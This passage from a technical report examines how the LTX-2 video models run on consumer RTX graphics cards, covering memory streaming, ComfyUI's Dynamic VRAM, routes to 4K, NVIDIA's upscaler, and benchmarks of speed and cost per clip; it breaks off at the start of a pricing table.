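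The copying estimate assumes that NVIDIA used the 8-bit checkpoint and the 20 steps it recommends, with three separate passes per step. It also assumes, pessimistically, that no copying overlapped with computing. The shorter clip probably needed 4 to 7 GB on top of the checkpoint, so the longer one should have exceeded the card's memory by about 6 GB at most. The table shows the estimate for that amount first, then for ComfyUI streaming the entire 20.4 GB network on every pass.

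| What crosses the link on each pass | Speed | Copying, 60 passes | Copying and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GB | 64 GB/s (PCIe 5.0) | 6 s | 54 to 98 s |
| Whole network, 20.4 GB | 64 GB/s (PCIe 5.0) | 19 s | 67 to 111 s |
| Whole network, 20.4 GB | 32 GB/s (PCIe 4.0) | 38 s | 86 to 130 s |
| Whole network, 20.4 GB | 17.1 GB/s (PCIe 4.0, not pinned) | 72 s | 120 to 164 s |

Even the worst case accounts for less than three minutes. On PCIe 5.0, which the RTX 5090 supports, at least 69 seconds remain unexplained. If the program ran the three passes of a step together, it would copy the weights once per step instead of three times, leaving more time unexplained.

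The software of January 2026 may have caused more of the delay than the link. Soon after adding LTX-2, ComfyUI fixed a performance problem with 8-bit multiplication when weights were offloaded, so the streamed layers may have computed more slowly than the others. On Windows, the graphics driver can also slow generation by automatically moving data into system RAM when VRAM fills up, because the GPU then has to reach that data over the PCIe link. Windows lists this memory as shared GPU memory. The three minutes could also include loading the text encoder or decoding the frames in pieces. NVIDIA doesn't specify the link, the ComfyUI version or what the timing covers, so these explanations can't be confirmed.

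Other tests suggest that streaming doesn't have to be this slow. In *Reduce RAM usage, fix VRAM OOMs, and fix Windows shared memory spilling*, rattus128 (2026) posted a log of the image model FLUX.2 running on an RTX 5090. ComfyUI kept 18.7 GB of the model on the card and offloaded 15.1 GB, yet 20 steps took 25 seconds, or 1.27 seconds each. Copying 15.1 GB over PCIe 5.0 takes about a quarter of a second, which would fit easily within a step.

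In November, NVIDIA (2026) streamed another of its video models, Cosmos 3 Nano, to a 12 GB RTX 5070. A 720p clip took almost 44 minutes and used at most 9.94 GiB (binary gigabytes) of VRAM. With the 35 steps in NVIDIA's instructions, that is about 75 seconds per step. Even if 40 GB of weights crossed the card's PCIe 5.0 link twice per step, the copying would take little more than a second of that. Almost all the time therefore went to other work, mainly computing, and a faster link would hardly have shortened the run.

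### How Dynamic VRAM works

Until early 2026, ComfyUI had to predict how much memory a model would need before running it. An estimate that was too low could cause an out-of-memory error, and one that was too high made ComfyUI move weights off the card unnecessarily. In the discussion under rattus128's code, MeiYi-dev reported this unnecessary offloading with LTX-2 on a computer with 16 GB of VRAM and 32 GB of system RAM. ComfyUI moved the whole network to system RAM before decoding the frames, although decoding in tiles needed only 4 GB of VRAM. System RAM then overflowed onto the disk, and the text encoder and the network had to load again after each change of prompt.

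Dynamic VRAM, the system that rattus128 built, became ComfyUI's default in March 2026. Instead of predicting memory use, it assigns memory while the model runs. ComfyUI describes the process roughly as follows:

1. **Reserving addresses.** When a model loads, ComfyUI reserves a range of virtual addresses on the GPU, enough for all the weights. These are only labels that the GPU can later connect to physical memory, so at this point they use no VRAM.
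2. **Allocating on demand.** Just before a layer runs, ComfyUI requests physical memory for its weights. If there is room, it copies them in and leaves them there for the next step.
3. **Making a temporary copy.** If there is no room, ComfyUI copies the weights into a temporary buffer and runs the layer. It then frees the buffer or uses it again for another streamed layer.
4. **Evicting by priority.** The most recently loaded model has priority over older ones. When it needs space, ComfyUI removes weights with lower priority from the card.

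Within a model, the weights at the start of the address range have the highest priority, according to *AI Model Dynamic Offloader*, the PyPI page for the memory manager behind Dynamic VRAM. Programs should therefore place the most important weights first.

ComfyUI uses a marker called the watermark to avoid repeatedly trying to load weights that don't fit on the card. Suppose the activations grow until blocks 41 to 48 have to leave the card. ComfyUI sets the watermark at block 41, and any later request for memory at or beyond that point fails immediately. Those blocks go straight to the temporary buffer, while blocks 1 to 40 stay on the card. Without the watermark, ComfyUI would try to find room for all eight blocks on every pass. ComfyUI resets the watermark when a workflow gives the model top priority again, for example to use it a second time.

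Dynamic VRAM also deals with the shared-memory problem on Windows. It checks the VRAM budget Windows sets for the program, and if data starts spilling into system RAM, it removes weights from the card until the rest fits. Weights are better to move than other data because the program needs each one only briefly and can copy it in advance.

### Benchmarks and limits

ComfyUI reported substantial speedups from Dynamic VRAM but didn't test LTX-2. It tested the video model Wan 2.2 on an 8 GB RTX 5060 under Windows, with 32 and 64 GB of system RAM, and FLUX.2 on a workstation card under Linux. Wan 2.2 uses two networks that together take 56 GB in 16 bits, so the test put heavy pressure on system RAM. The clips had 81 frames of 320 by 320 pixels. At that size, loading the model takes a long time compared with computing the video, so a 720p LTX-2 clip would probably speed up less.

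In rattus128's FLUX.2 test, Dynamic VRAM cut the total time by 12%, from 39.6 to 34.8 seconds. The average time per step rose from 1.27 to 1.41 seconds, probably because Dynamic VRAM loads the weights during the first step instead of beforehand. ComfyUI therefore recommends comparing the time for the whole workflow.

Out-of-memory errors can still occur. ComfyUI wrote that Dynamic VRAM should eliminate crashes "caused by insufficient weight offloading", but removing weights can't help if the activations alone are too large. In *OOM crash on 7b_int8*, KottCh posted a log in which a video upscaler ran out of memory with Dynamic VRAM on. PyTorch had already allocated 13.19 GiB and needed another 999 MiB. The model's weights took up less than 8 GB, so activations probably took up much of the rest. The solution is then a smaller or shorter clip, or smaller tiles.

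GGUF, a popular compressed format that ComfyUI can load only with an add-on, didn't benefit from the first version. An early tester, zwukong, found that LTX-2 in this format ran at a quarter of its previous speed. Kijai replied that a card with little VRAM doesn't need GGUF, because streaming works well and the official 8-bit format allows faster multiplication. The smaller GGUF files mainly help when system RAM is short.

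In March, ComfyUI had no plans to support Dynamic VRAM under WSL, which runs Linux programs inside Windows. Programs in WSL can't use the Windows functions that detect spilling, and rattus128 thought this might be impossible to fix. Dynamic VRAM has stayed on under WSL since version 0.33.1 of 13 August, according to ComfyUI's *Changelog* (2026). The entry doesn't mention spilling, so people who see sudden slowdowns in WSL may still do better with ordinary Windows or Linux. Rattus128 found offloading clearly faster on Linux than on Windows on the same computer.

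Several other changes in 2026 affect streaming on RTX cards:

- **Between March and June**, ComfyUI began fetching blocks ahead of time, which it described as notably faster for LTX. It also added options for keeping some VRAM free for other programs.
- **In August**, it changed how it pins weights, and stopped pinning too much memory on Linux computers that have no disk space set aside as extra RAM.
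- **In September**, it added a memory compiler to reduce the time lost to repeatedly allocating VRAM.
- **In November**, it fixed a fast 8-bit mode that had been falling back to slower BF16 calculations when Dynamic VRAM was on.

Most of the timings above predate these changes. NVIDIA's three-minute example predates even Dynamic VRAM, so it is little help in estimating how long the same clip would take in December 2026.

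### Streaming in Lightricks' own code

People who run LTX-2.5 from Python can stream weights without ComfyUI. In Lightricks' *PyTorch API*, `--offload cpu` streams them from system RAM layer by layer, and `--offload disk` reads them from disk as needed, which uses the least memory but is slower. For consumer cards, Lightricks suggests combining `--offload cpu` with `--quantization fp8-cast`, which converts the network to FP8. Users must set these options themselves, whereas ComfyUI adjusts to the available memory during the run.

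Diffusers, a Python library from Hugging Face, has a similar feature. The LTX-2 example in its documentation turns on sequential CPU offloading, which keeps the model in system RAM and moves its parts to the card one at a time.

### When system RAM runs out

Streaming makes system RAM the limit instead of VRAM, because system RAM has to hold the offloaded weights, the text encoder, the decoders and everything else running on the computer. NVIDIA's test computers for Cosmos 3 Nano had about 128 GB of system RAM, though NVIDIA didn't present that as a minimum. ComfyUI developed Dynamic VRAM partly because system RAM had become so expensive.

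When memory runs short, the operating system normally writes data to the page file. Model weights don't need this because they are already in the checkpoint file. Dynamic VRAM therefore lets Windows or Linux drop the copy in system RAM immediately if another program needs the space, and ComfyUI rereads the weights from the checkpoint when it needs them. For the same reason, ComfyUI no longer copies a model from VRAM back to system RAM when unloading it.

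As a result, Windows may show almost all system RAM in use, even though other programs can still use much of it. Linux counts the same memory as disk cache, so ComfyUI appears to use very little.

Reading from disk is still much slower than reading from RAM. A fast PCIe 4.0 SSD reads about 7 GB per second. If all 10 GB of streamed weights in the earlier example came from this drive, each pass would need 1.4 seconds of reading, for a total of 11 seconds over the distilled model's 8 passes or 86 seconds over the full model's 60. An older SATA drive, at about 0.55 GB per second, would take nearly two and a half minutes for the distilled model and 18 minutes for the full one. The added delay can be shorter than this because some of the reading can happen during computation, and any weights that remain in RAM don't have to be read from disk.

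For this case, ComfyUI now reads model files with several threads at once, and since September it has detected fast SSDs and automatically turned on a special mode for them. In March, its developers hoped that a fast enough drive might eventually allow streaming entirely from disk without slowdown, depending on the model and the hardware. By the formula above, that would require each pass to take at least as long as the disk read.

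For a computer that is only slightly short of RAM, rattus128 suggested starting ComfyUI with `--disable-pinned-memory` and comparing the speed with and without the flag. Turning pinning off slows copying to the card but lets the operating system manage the available RAM more freely. The distilled model is safer on such a computer because it makes far fewer passes.

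## How the pipeline reaches 4K

Lightricks and NVIDIA both advertised 4K video in January 2026, but LTX-2 users can produce a 4K file in several ways. The methods in the table all output about 8.3 million pixels per frame, but they differ in how much of the detail comes from the model and how much graphics memory they need.

| Method | Source of the fine detail | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Generating at 4K from the start | LTX-2, over all denoising steps | weights plus activations for every 4K token |
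| Generating a smaller clip, enlarging its latent and refining the whole clip | LTX-2, over a few extra steps | about the same as generating at 4K |
| Enlarging the latent and refining it in overlapping tiles | LTX-2, one tile at a time | weights plus activations for one tile |
| Enlarging the finished frames | a small separate network that sharpens the existing picture | little more than one frame before and after |

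In NVIDIA's January example, a four-second 720p clip probably needed 4 to 7 GB of VRAM on top of the weights. A 4K clip of the same length has 9.3 times as many tokens, so it would need roughly 37 to 65 GB. Weight streaming doesn't reduce this memory, because the activations stay on the card. Refining a whole enlarged clip saves time but has the same peak memory use. For clips of several seconds, the practical options on a GeForce card are therefore tiles and frame upscaling.

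### The paper's route to 1080p

HaCohen and colleagues combine enlargement and tiling in a method they call multi-scale, multi-tile inference:

1. **Base.** LTX-2 generates a latent for a clip of about 0.5 megapixels per frame. This stage settles the composition, the motion and the timing between sound and picture.
2. **Latent upscaling.** A separate network enlarges the video latent. The clip now has more tokens, but not yet the fine detail that belongs in them.
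3. **Tiled refinement.** The program cuts the enlarged latent into tiles that overlap in space and time. LTX-2 refines each tile on its own, adding details such as skin texture. The program then blends the tiles and decodes the result into frames.

A base of 960 by 544 pixels fits the paper's description, since it has 0.52 megapixels and doubles to 1920 by 1088. For the five-second workshop clip, the base would have 8,160 video tokens and the enlarged version 32,640, so each pass over the enlarged version takes between 4 and 16 times as much computation. But most of the steps can run on the small version. With the step counts from the sparse-attention test (30 at low resolution and 3 after enlargement), the two stages together need between a sixth and a third of the computation of 30 steps at full size.

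Tiling then reduces memory use. Suppose the program divides the enlarged picture, which is 60 blocks wide and 34 high, into four tiles of 32 by 19 blocks, with neighboring tiles overlapping by four blocks. Each tile has 9,728 tokens, or 30% of the total, so activations should need about 30% as much memory. Because of the overlap, LTX-2 processes 19% more tokens in all, but attention takes only about a third as much computation because the network compares tokens only within a tile.

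The disadvantage is that LTX-2 refines each tile without access to the rest of the picture. If the workshop's back wall spans two tiles, the model could give the bricks a slightly different texture in each. The shared base and the blending should limit such mismatches, but the paper has no measurements of how well they work.

HaCohen and colleagues present the method as a way to reach 1080p, while the launch announcements promised 4K. Doubling the width and height a second time would take 1920 by 1088 to 3840 by 2176, and small tiles would limit memory use, but the paper doesn't report a test of this. The higher resolution may not help much, since NVIDIA found that LTX-2 usually looks best at 1080p.

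### Can a consumer card generate 4K directly?

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a GeForce card generates several seconds of 4K video with LTX-2 in one go. Evetech, a South African PC retailer, writes that the RTX 4090 handles 4K generation "capably" and that the RTX 5090 takes a few minutes per clip. These sales claims are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's report that generating eight seconds of 720p video exceeds the RTX 5090's memory. Evetech may have meant clips that another program had upscaled.

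An RTX 5090 could probably handle a very short 4K clip by streaming part of the model. One second of 4K video (25 frames) has 32,640 tokens, the same number as five seconds at 1080p. By the estimate above, it would need about 11 to 20 GB in addition to the weights.

The closest published test used a different model and a lower resolution. In *The Best Open-Weight 2K Upscaler for MiniMax H3 Video?* (2026), Sogni Labs, which runs an AI video service, doubled the latent of a MiniMax H3 clip and refined it on an RTX 5090. The 15-second result measured 2688 by 1536 pixels, half as many pixels as 4K. The job took more than 14 minutes, and memory use peaked at 31,466 of the card's 32,607 MiB (binary megabytes). Some of that memory may have held weights that the program kept on the card because there was room.

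In its launch post, NVIDIA wrote that generating 4K video on a PC is "near impossible" because most models don't fit in VRAM, but a few paragraphs later it credited LTX-2 with up to 20 seconds of 4K.

### From a 3D scene to a video clip

NVIDIA's full workflow has three parts, which users can also run separately: making 3D objects, turning a 3D scene into two still pictures, and using LTX-2 to generate the video between them. NVIDIA demonstrates it with a shot in the style of a 1960s puppet show. Two marionette pilots sit on the bridge of a spaceship, and the camera moves forward between them to the front windows, where a space station floats above a planet.

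To make the 3D objects for a scene, the user types a short description, such as "spaceship bridge". A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggests objects and writes a prompt for each. NVIDIA's SANA generates preview images, and Microsoft's TRELLIS turns the chosen ones into 3D models. People who already have suitable 3D models, or prefer to build them in Blender, can skip this part.

**Making the key frames.** The user arranges the objects in Blender and places a camera. ComfyUI, running through a Blender add-on, produces a depth map, a gray picture in which the brightness of each point shows its distance from the camera. The image model FLUX.1 Depth uses this map and a written prompt to make the first frame, a photorealistic picture with the same layout and perspective. For the last frame, the user places a second camera near the windows and repeats the process.

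The user loads both key frames into a ComfyUI template for LTX-2.3 and describes the motion between them. NVIDIA recommends working at 720p until the clip looks right, then generating it again at 1920 by 1088. The second run starts from different noise, so the movement between the key frames can change. Enlarging the latent of the approved clip would preserve the movement better. Finally, RTX Video Super Resolution enlarges the frames to 4K, threefold from 720p or twofold from 1080p.

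The outputs are not exactly 4K, which is 3840 by 2160. Tripling 1280 by 704 gives 3840 by 2112, which is 48 rows too few, and doubling 1920 by 1088 gives 3840 by 2176, which is 16 rows too many.

The main benefit over a text prompt is more control over where things appear in the picture. When NVIDIA released the image part of the workflow, it argued that people find it hard to describe composition, camera angles and object placement in words, and harder still to adjust them. With a prompt, a user can ask for a pilot on the left, but can't easily specify how far left or how much of the window the pilot's head should cover. In Blender, the user moves the pilot or the camera and makes a new picture.

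The control is weaker between the key frames, where only the prompt guides LTX-2.3. A depth map also contains no colors or materials, so the image model could give a pilot different clothes in the two pictures. NVIDIA's sample prompt describes the yellow jumpsuits and specifies consistent skin tones and features.

Even the last frame isn't guaranteed. NVIDIA lists it as a known issue that the clip may not end on the supplied picture, and suggests these fixes:

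- raise the strength of the last frame to 1.0
- place it 12 frames before the end, so that the model has time to settle
- keep the clip to 121 frames, or about five seconds.

A character's appearance can also change partway through a clip. NVIDIA treats this as a limitation of the model and recommends short clips with one clear motion. For a character who appears in many clips, it suggests training a LoRA.

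### What RTX Video Super Resolution can and cannot add

NVIDIA released its upscaler in early 2023, three years before LTX-2 came out, to improve video playback in the Chrome and Edge browsers. *Pixel Perfect*, NVIDIA's announcement at the time, explains that the network learned to recognize compression damage in low-quality video. NVIDIA trained it on camera footage and game recordings in 4K or higher, according to *DLPP*, the upscaler's model card.

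The network takes one finished color frame and returns a larger one. It receives no prompt, no latent and, according to the model card, no neighboring frames, so nothing in its input identifies a gray smudge on the spaceship's console as a dial. It can sharpen the edge of the console and remove blocky patches, but lettering that LTX-2.3 drew as a blur will still be a blur in the 4K version, only cleaner. NVIDIA's technical documentation, *Video Super Resolution*, claims that the upscaler can reconstruct fine details and textures. It also advises against using the high-bitrate modes on heavily compressed or severely blurred video whose underlying information is "irrecoverable".

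*RTX VSR*, a page from the online upscaling service Upsampler, describes the results as sharp and free of flicker, without invented detail. For badly degraded footage, it recommends SeedVR2, a slower upscaler with open weights.

The source resolution matters for the same reason. Upscaling a 720p clip to 4K triples its width and height, so the upscaler has to fill in eight of every nine pixels. From 1080p, it fills in three of every four and starts with more real detail from LTX-2.3.

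NVIDIA recommends the Ultra mode in its video guide, but the documentation describes the standard modes, including Ultra, as suited to typical compressed video. Frames straight from LTX-2.3's decoder have never gone through video compression, so the high-bitrate modes, which NVIDIA intends for sources with few compression artifacts, might suit them better. These modes are available in NVIDIA's Python package for developers.

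NVIDIA tested the upscaler on a few dozen popular YouTube videos, so its published quality scores are of little use for judging results on AI-generated clips. The scores use NIQE, which measures how natural a picture looks (lower is better). Ordinary bicubic resizing scored 6.43, the Ultra AI setting 5.42, and Low, the fastest AI setting, 5.37. The fastest setting is unlikely to give the best picture, so NIQE probably isn't precise enough to rank the settings. NVIDIA relied mainly on ratings by its engineers, but the model card doesn't include them.

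### The claim of 30 times the speed

In a March 2026 post, NVIDIA wrote that the upscaler's Python package enlarges video to 4K with a fraction of the VRAM that popular local alternatives use, and 30 times faster. NVIDIA did not name those alternatives or give a clip length, graphics card or memory figure. The test settings in the post apply to generating clips and images, not to upscaling.

The closest outside test, published by Sogni Labs in September, enlarged a 6.6-second clip from 768p to 1440p on an RTX 4090. Each method ran once, and the times include loading the model and saving the video. FlashVSR is another open-weight upscaler, and Lanczos is a conventional resizing formula that ran on the CPU.

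| Method | Complete job | Relative to NVIDIA | Time beyond Lanczos | Relative to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanczos | 28.8 s | 0.7 | none | none |
| NVIDIA, Ultra setting | 40.2 s | 1 | 11.4 s | 1 |
| FlashVSR | 186.0 s | 4.6 | 157.2 s | 14 |
| SeedVR2 | 647.5 s | 16 | 618.7 s | 54 |

NVIDIA's upscaler finished the complete job about 5 times as fast as FlashVSR and 16 times as fast as SeedVR2. The last two columns subtract the Lanczos time as a rough allowance for reading and saving the video. That time also includes some resizing, so the ratios in those columns are probably too high. They still show that a factor of 30 is plausible if NVIDIA timed only the upscaling and compared its upscaler with a slow program such as SeedVR2.

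The network itself takes little time. NVIDIA's model card lists 2.59 milliseconds for a 1080p frame at the Ultra setting on an RTX 4090, or 0.6 seconds for the 240 frames of a ten-second clip. Loading, copying and saving take up most of the wait. ComfyUI lists about 52 seconds for FlashVSR to bring a ten-second 720p clip to 4K, more than 80 times as long as NVIDIA's network needs for its calculations alone. FlashVSR's time is still shorter than the "minutes" that NVIDIA attributed to existing upscalers. SeedVR2 does take minutes, needing about 312 seconds on an RTX 5090 just to reach 1080p.

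An earlier figure also suggests that the upscaler used for comparison was slow. TweakTown reported in January that the new node would cut the time for a ten-second 4K clip from 10 minutes to 3. If the whole saving came from upscaling 30 times faster, the old upscaler took a little over 7 minutes and the new one about 15 seconds. The full clip would be ready only 3.3 times as fast because generation would take as long as before.

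The gain in speed came with some loss of detail. Sogni Labs found that FlashVSR added the sharpest new detail but shimmered whenever the camera moved, and the camera moves in NVIDIA's spaceship shot. Refining MiniMax H3's enlarged latent gave slightly softer but stable pictures. On an RTX 5090, this took 474 seconds and 20.2 GiB, while FlashVSR needed 116 seconds and 26.8 GiB. Sogni Labs offers both methods on its own service, so it had no obvious reason to favor NVIDIA on speed. It cautioned that its results don't settle which upscaler is best for 4K.

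### Delivery dates and hardware

NVIDIA missed its February target for the upscaler by at least nine days. PyPI's *recent updates for nvidia-vfx* (2026) dates the first Python package to 9 March, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Brings RTX-Acceleration To ComfyUI For Faster AI Video Gen* (2026) reported the ComfyUI node the next day.

The complete Blender workflow was available by the following week, when NVIDIA linked to its guide in a post for GTC, the company's conference of 16 to 19 March. The post describes the guide as "launched at CES", but NVIDIA had only announced the workflow there. The new pieces were the upscaler node and the LTX-2.3 template that joined everything together. NVIDIA's January tutorial for beginners had already pointed to the Blender image tool, and the page for the 3D object generator dates from 2025 or earlier.

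NVIDIA lists the hardware for the first two parts in NVIDIA's *3D Object Generation* and NVIDIA's *3D Guided Generative AI*. These parts need more VRAM than the smallest cards that can run LTX-2:

| Part of the workflow | Cards | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3D objects | any RTX card with enough VRAM | 16 GB of VRAM, 48 GB of system RAM |
| Key frames from Blender | GeForce RTX 5090, 5080, 4090 and 4080; laptop RTX 4090; RTX 6000 workstation card (Ada Lovelace) | 16 GB of VRAM, 48 GB of system RAM |
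| Video clip | NVIDIA's settings for the first LTX-2 start at 8 GB | depends on length and resolution |
| Upscaling to 4K | RTX 20 series and newer | no minimum listed |

NVIDIA's list of cards for the key frames leaves out the RTX 5070 Ti, which also has 16 GB, possibly because NVIDIA listed only the cards it tested. NVIDIA recommends finishing each part before starting the next so that the models don't compete for memory.

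Someone with an 8 or 12 GB card can still use the second half of the workflow. LTX-2.3 accepts any two pictures as its first and last frames, including photographs, drawings and plain Blender renders, and the upscaler works on cards with too little memory for the 3D tools.

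## Speed and cost per clip on RTX cards

An RTX 5090 can make a five-second 1080p clip in about a minute, using less than one cent of electricity. LTX charges 30 to 85 cents to generate a clip of that size on its servers, and delivers it sooner. Whether local generation saves money depends mostly on the price of the hardware and the number of clips, and much less on the speedups NVIDIA advertises.

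### What NVIDIA's multiples combine

In January 2026, NVIDIA put the speedup at 3x for 4-bit models and 2x for 8-bit ones. In March, NVIDIA gave 2.5x and 1.7x. All four figures include a 40% gain from improvements to ComfyUI since September 2025, which don't depend on the smaller formats. Dividing by 1.4 gives a rough idea of how much the smaller format adds:

| NVIDIA's claim | Total speedup | Without the software gain |
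|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, January | 3x | 2.1x |
| 8-bit, January | 2x | 1.4x |
| 4-bit, March | 2.5x | 1.8x |
| 8-bit, March | 1.7x | 1.2x |

The last column is the relevant one for LTX-2 users. Lightricks released the model's weights in January 2026, so the public never ran it on the slower September software.

The 40% may not apply exactly to LTX-2 either. An earlier NVIDIA post, *Get Started Using Generative AI for Content Creation With ComfyUI*, reported a gain of "up to 40%" on an RTX 5090 and may refer to the same work. The test used 20 steps at 1024 by 1024 pixels, a typical size for still images.

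Some of the largest speedups from lower-precision formats also came from image models. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Boosts RTX AI PCs With 35% Faster LLM* reported up to 4.6x for 4-bit versions of FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. If the average was 3x, as NVIDIA told developers, some models must have gained less than 3x. ComfyUI promised only about 2x over 8-bit or 16-bit models "when everything works correctly", and ran its tests on an RTX 5070 Ti and an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card.

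NVIDIA's March chart includes LTX-2, tested on an RTX 5090 with a 100-frame clip at 512 by 768 pixels and 20 steps. The clip is about 5,000 tokens, roughly a third as many as a five-second 720p clip. The 4-bit format speeds up the linear layers, so it helps more on a small clip, where attention takes up less of the computing time and the linear layers take up more.

An RTX 5090 has to stream part of LTX-2's main network in BF16, but not in 8 or 4 bits. A small clip also takes less time to compute, so less of the copying can happen during computation. Some of the speedup may therefore come from avoiding streaming, in which case a card with enough memory for the BF16 version would gain less.

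### The same clip in three formats

The most complete public comparison is *LTX-2.3-quants*, for which Hippotes converted LTX-2.3 to several formats in March 2026 and timed them on an RTX 5090. The computer ran Windows 11, PyTorch built for CUDA 13, and the SageAttention add-on, which speeds up attention. Each run generated 121 frames at 960 by 544 pixels in 8 steps without guidance, doubled the width and height, and refined the result in 4 more steps. The times exclude processing the prompt, which the program had already done.

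| Format | Distilled model | Speedup over BF16 | Full model with distillation LoRA | Speedup over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 54 s | 1.6x | 57 s | 1.6x |
| 4-bit, some layers in 16 bits | 57 s | 1.5x | 59 s | 1.5x |
| 8-bit | 61 s | 1.4x | 61 s | 1.5x |
| BF16 | 87 s | 1x | 91 s | 1x |

The 8-bit result is in line with NVIDIA's claims, excluding the software gain. The 4-bit result falls short, and going from 8 bits to 4 saved only seven seconds. Hippotes found that the smaller formats looked a bit "fuzzy" around the edges, though motion, sound and lighting were still good. RTX 40 cards can calculate in FP8 but not in NVFP4, so their owners are missing less than the headline figures suggest.

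Whole clips gain less than individual layers because the format speeds up only part of the work:

speedup of the clip = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Here p is the share of the original time spent in the layers that become faster, and s is how much faster they become. NVIDIA measured an s of 3 to 4 for 4-bit linear layers. If those layers took half the original time and ran four times as fast, the clip would finish 1.6 times as fast, which is what Hippotes measured. For the clip to finish three times as fast, they would have to take at least 89% of the original time.

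The rest of the time goes to attention, enlarging the latent, decoding the frames and converting activations to the smaller format. The estimate of one half is rough, because the BF16 version of LTX-2.3 also exceeds the card's memory and streaming may have slowed it.

### Timings by card

Most timings for other cards come from individual users, who often leave out settings. codeshrew (2026) gave nearly all the settings for an RTX 3090 in a PC with 64 GB of system RAM. guillaume127 gave only a total time for an RTX 4090 in *LTX 2.5 (22B Distilled Transformer)*, the page for an 8-bit conversion. In *LTX 2.5 on RTX 3060*, LabMike3D ran the slowest card in the table, a 12 GB RTX 3060, with ComfyUI's default workflow. Two more reports come from *LTX 2.5 I2V basic workflow on ComfyUI is stuck forever*, a Hugging Face discussion.

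| Card | Version and format | Clip | Steps | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, 12 GB | LTX-2.5, format not stated | 15 s, 960 × 544 | not stated | about 5 min | LabMike3D |
| RTX 3090 | LTX-2 distilled, 8-bit | 121 frames, 1280 × 720 | 8 + 3 | 96 s | codeshrew |
| RTX 3090 | LTX-2 distilled, 8-bit | 121 frames, 1920 × 1088 | 8 + 3 | 198 s | codeshrew |
| RTX 3090 | LTX-2.5, format not stated | 5 s, size not stated | not stated | about 2.5 min | Hugging Face discussion |
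| RTX 4090 | LTX-2.5 distilled, 8-bit | not stated | not stated | 99 s | guillaume127 |
| RTX 5090 | LTX-2 full model, probably 8-bit | 4 s, 720p | 20 | about 25 s | NVIDIA |
| RTX 5090 | LTX-2.3 distilled, 8-bit | 121 frames, 1920 × 1088 | 8 + 4 | 61 s | Hippotes |
| RTX 5090 | LTX-2.5, format not stated | 15 s, 720 × 1280 | not stated | about 3 min | Hugging Face discussion |

The two 1080p results with complete settings suggest that an RTX 5090 is about three times as fast as an RTX 3090. The comparison isn't exact, since the two users ran different versions of LTX and only the 5090 can multiply in FP8. On the RTX 3090, a 1080p clip took 2.1 times as long as a 720p clip with 2.3 times as many pixels, so the quadratic growth of attention computation hardly affected the time at these sizes.

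The first clip of a session takes longer because the model has to load from disk. codeshrew waited about 3.5 minutes for a first 720p clip with the 8-bit model and 13 minutes with the BF16 model. The BF16 file overflowed the system RAM and used 33 GB of swap space on the disk, compared with about 10 GB for the 8-bit file. An RTX 3090 can't calculate in FP8, but using the smaller file still saves time.

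Data left in the card's memory can also slow generation. guillaume127 found that LTX-2.5's text encoder took up about 14.6 GB on an RTX 4090. If the encoder stayed in memory, the 20 GB main network no longer fit, and each step took 16 seconds. Clearing the encoder first cut the total time from more than 10 minutes to 99 seconds. Eight steps at 16 seconds each take only about two minutes, so most of the slow run's time must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to loading or decoding.

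Loremotion's unsigned guide *The Best GPUs for Running Open-Source AI Video Models in 2026* (2026) compares cards at the same settings. It reports that LTX-2.3 in WanGP takes 72 seconds to generate a five-second 720p clip on an RTX 3090, 44 on an RTX 4090 and 31 on an RTX 5090, and that a 12 GB RTX 3060 runs out of memory. That may be true at those settings, but LabMike3D made a longer clip on the same card with LTX-2.5 in ComfyUI.

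The RTX 5090 is 1.4 times as fast as the 4090 in Loremotion's figures and 1.8 times as fast in Valdi's *rtx 5090 vs 4090 in the real world*. Valdi ran another video model, Wan 2.1, more than 100 times on each card, and the runs averaged 419 seconds on the 5090 and 763 seconds on the 4090.

No reviewer seems to have published LTX timings for the RTX 5070 Ti or 5080. With 16 GB of VRAM, both cards depend on streaming, so estimates based only on processor speed would probably be too optimistic.

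### Speed gains in LTX-2.5

On 11 August 2026, NVIDIA announced that LTX-2.5 was up to 20% faster and used 40% less memory on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB. NVIDIA didn't specify the baseline, which Runpod took to be earlier LTX releases. The claim doesn't cover GeForce cards.

Decoding in the new version can take more time than a 20% speed gain saves. In the Hugging Face discussion, the user DAK25 reported that an RTX 5090 spent 1.5 minutes generating a 15-second clip and another 1.5 minutes decoding it. If the 20% gain applied only to generation, generation time would drop from 90 seconds to 75, and the total from 180 to 165.

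Decoding initially froze on this card and, with a 10-second clip, on another user's RTX 3090. Reducing the decoder's tile size from 768 to 512 fixed the problem on both. The RTX 3090 owner reported that a five-second clip took about 2.5 minutes, but also quoted a ComfyUI message giving 254 seconds, which is more than four minutes. The longer time may include loading the model.

### Local and hosted speed

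Users of LTX's online service waited 23.7 seconds in total for a ten-second 1080p clip made with LTX-2.5, according to company measurements that Runpod reported. At Hippotes' speeds, an RTX 5090 would need 108 seconds at 4-bit precision or 122 seconds at 8-bit to make two five-second clips with LTX-2.3. An RTX 3090 would need more than six and a half minutes to make the same two clips with LTX-2. One continuous ten-second clip would probably take longer than two five-second clips because attention requires more computation on longer clips.

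LTX also advertises generating a ten-second clip in 6.8 seconds, but that took two GB200s, which are data-center processors. Runpod used this figure to call LTX 7.6 times as fast as the nearest closed competitor, Gemini Omni Flash, which took 52 seconds through Google's service. When both models run through hosted services, LTX is 2.2 times as fast.

An RTX 5090 running LTX-2.3 should finish ten seconds of video sooner than three online models. LTX measured 180 seconds for MiniMax H3, 317 for Seedance 2.5 and 398 for Kling 3.0 Pro. However, all three rate higher than LTX in most independent voting.

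### Electricity and hosted prices

At $0.20 per kWh, the electricity to generate a clip costs less than a cent on either an RTX 5090 or an RTX 3090. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so 800 watts is a reasonable allowance for the whole PC. Running it for 61 seconds uses 0.014 kWh, which costs about 0.3 cents. A PC with an RTX 3090 might draw 550 watts and takes 198 seconds, which would cost about 0.6 cents.

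LTX is therefore right to describe the marginal cost of local generation as "near-zero", but marginal cost leaves out the hardware. Loremotion tries to include it and arrives at $0.0008 per clip on an RTX 3090, which is less than the electricity alone would cost. The guide apparently spreads the card's $750 price over more than 900,000 clips, or about two years of nonstop generation.

LTX's *Pricing* lists hosted generation by the second of finished video. In late November 2026, a five-second clip from text or an image cost:

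| Hosted model | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
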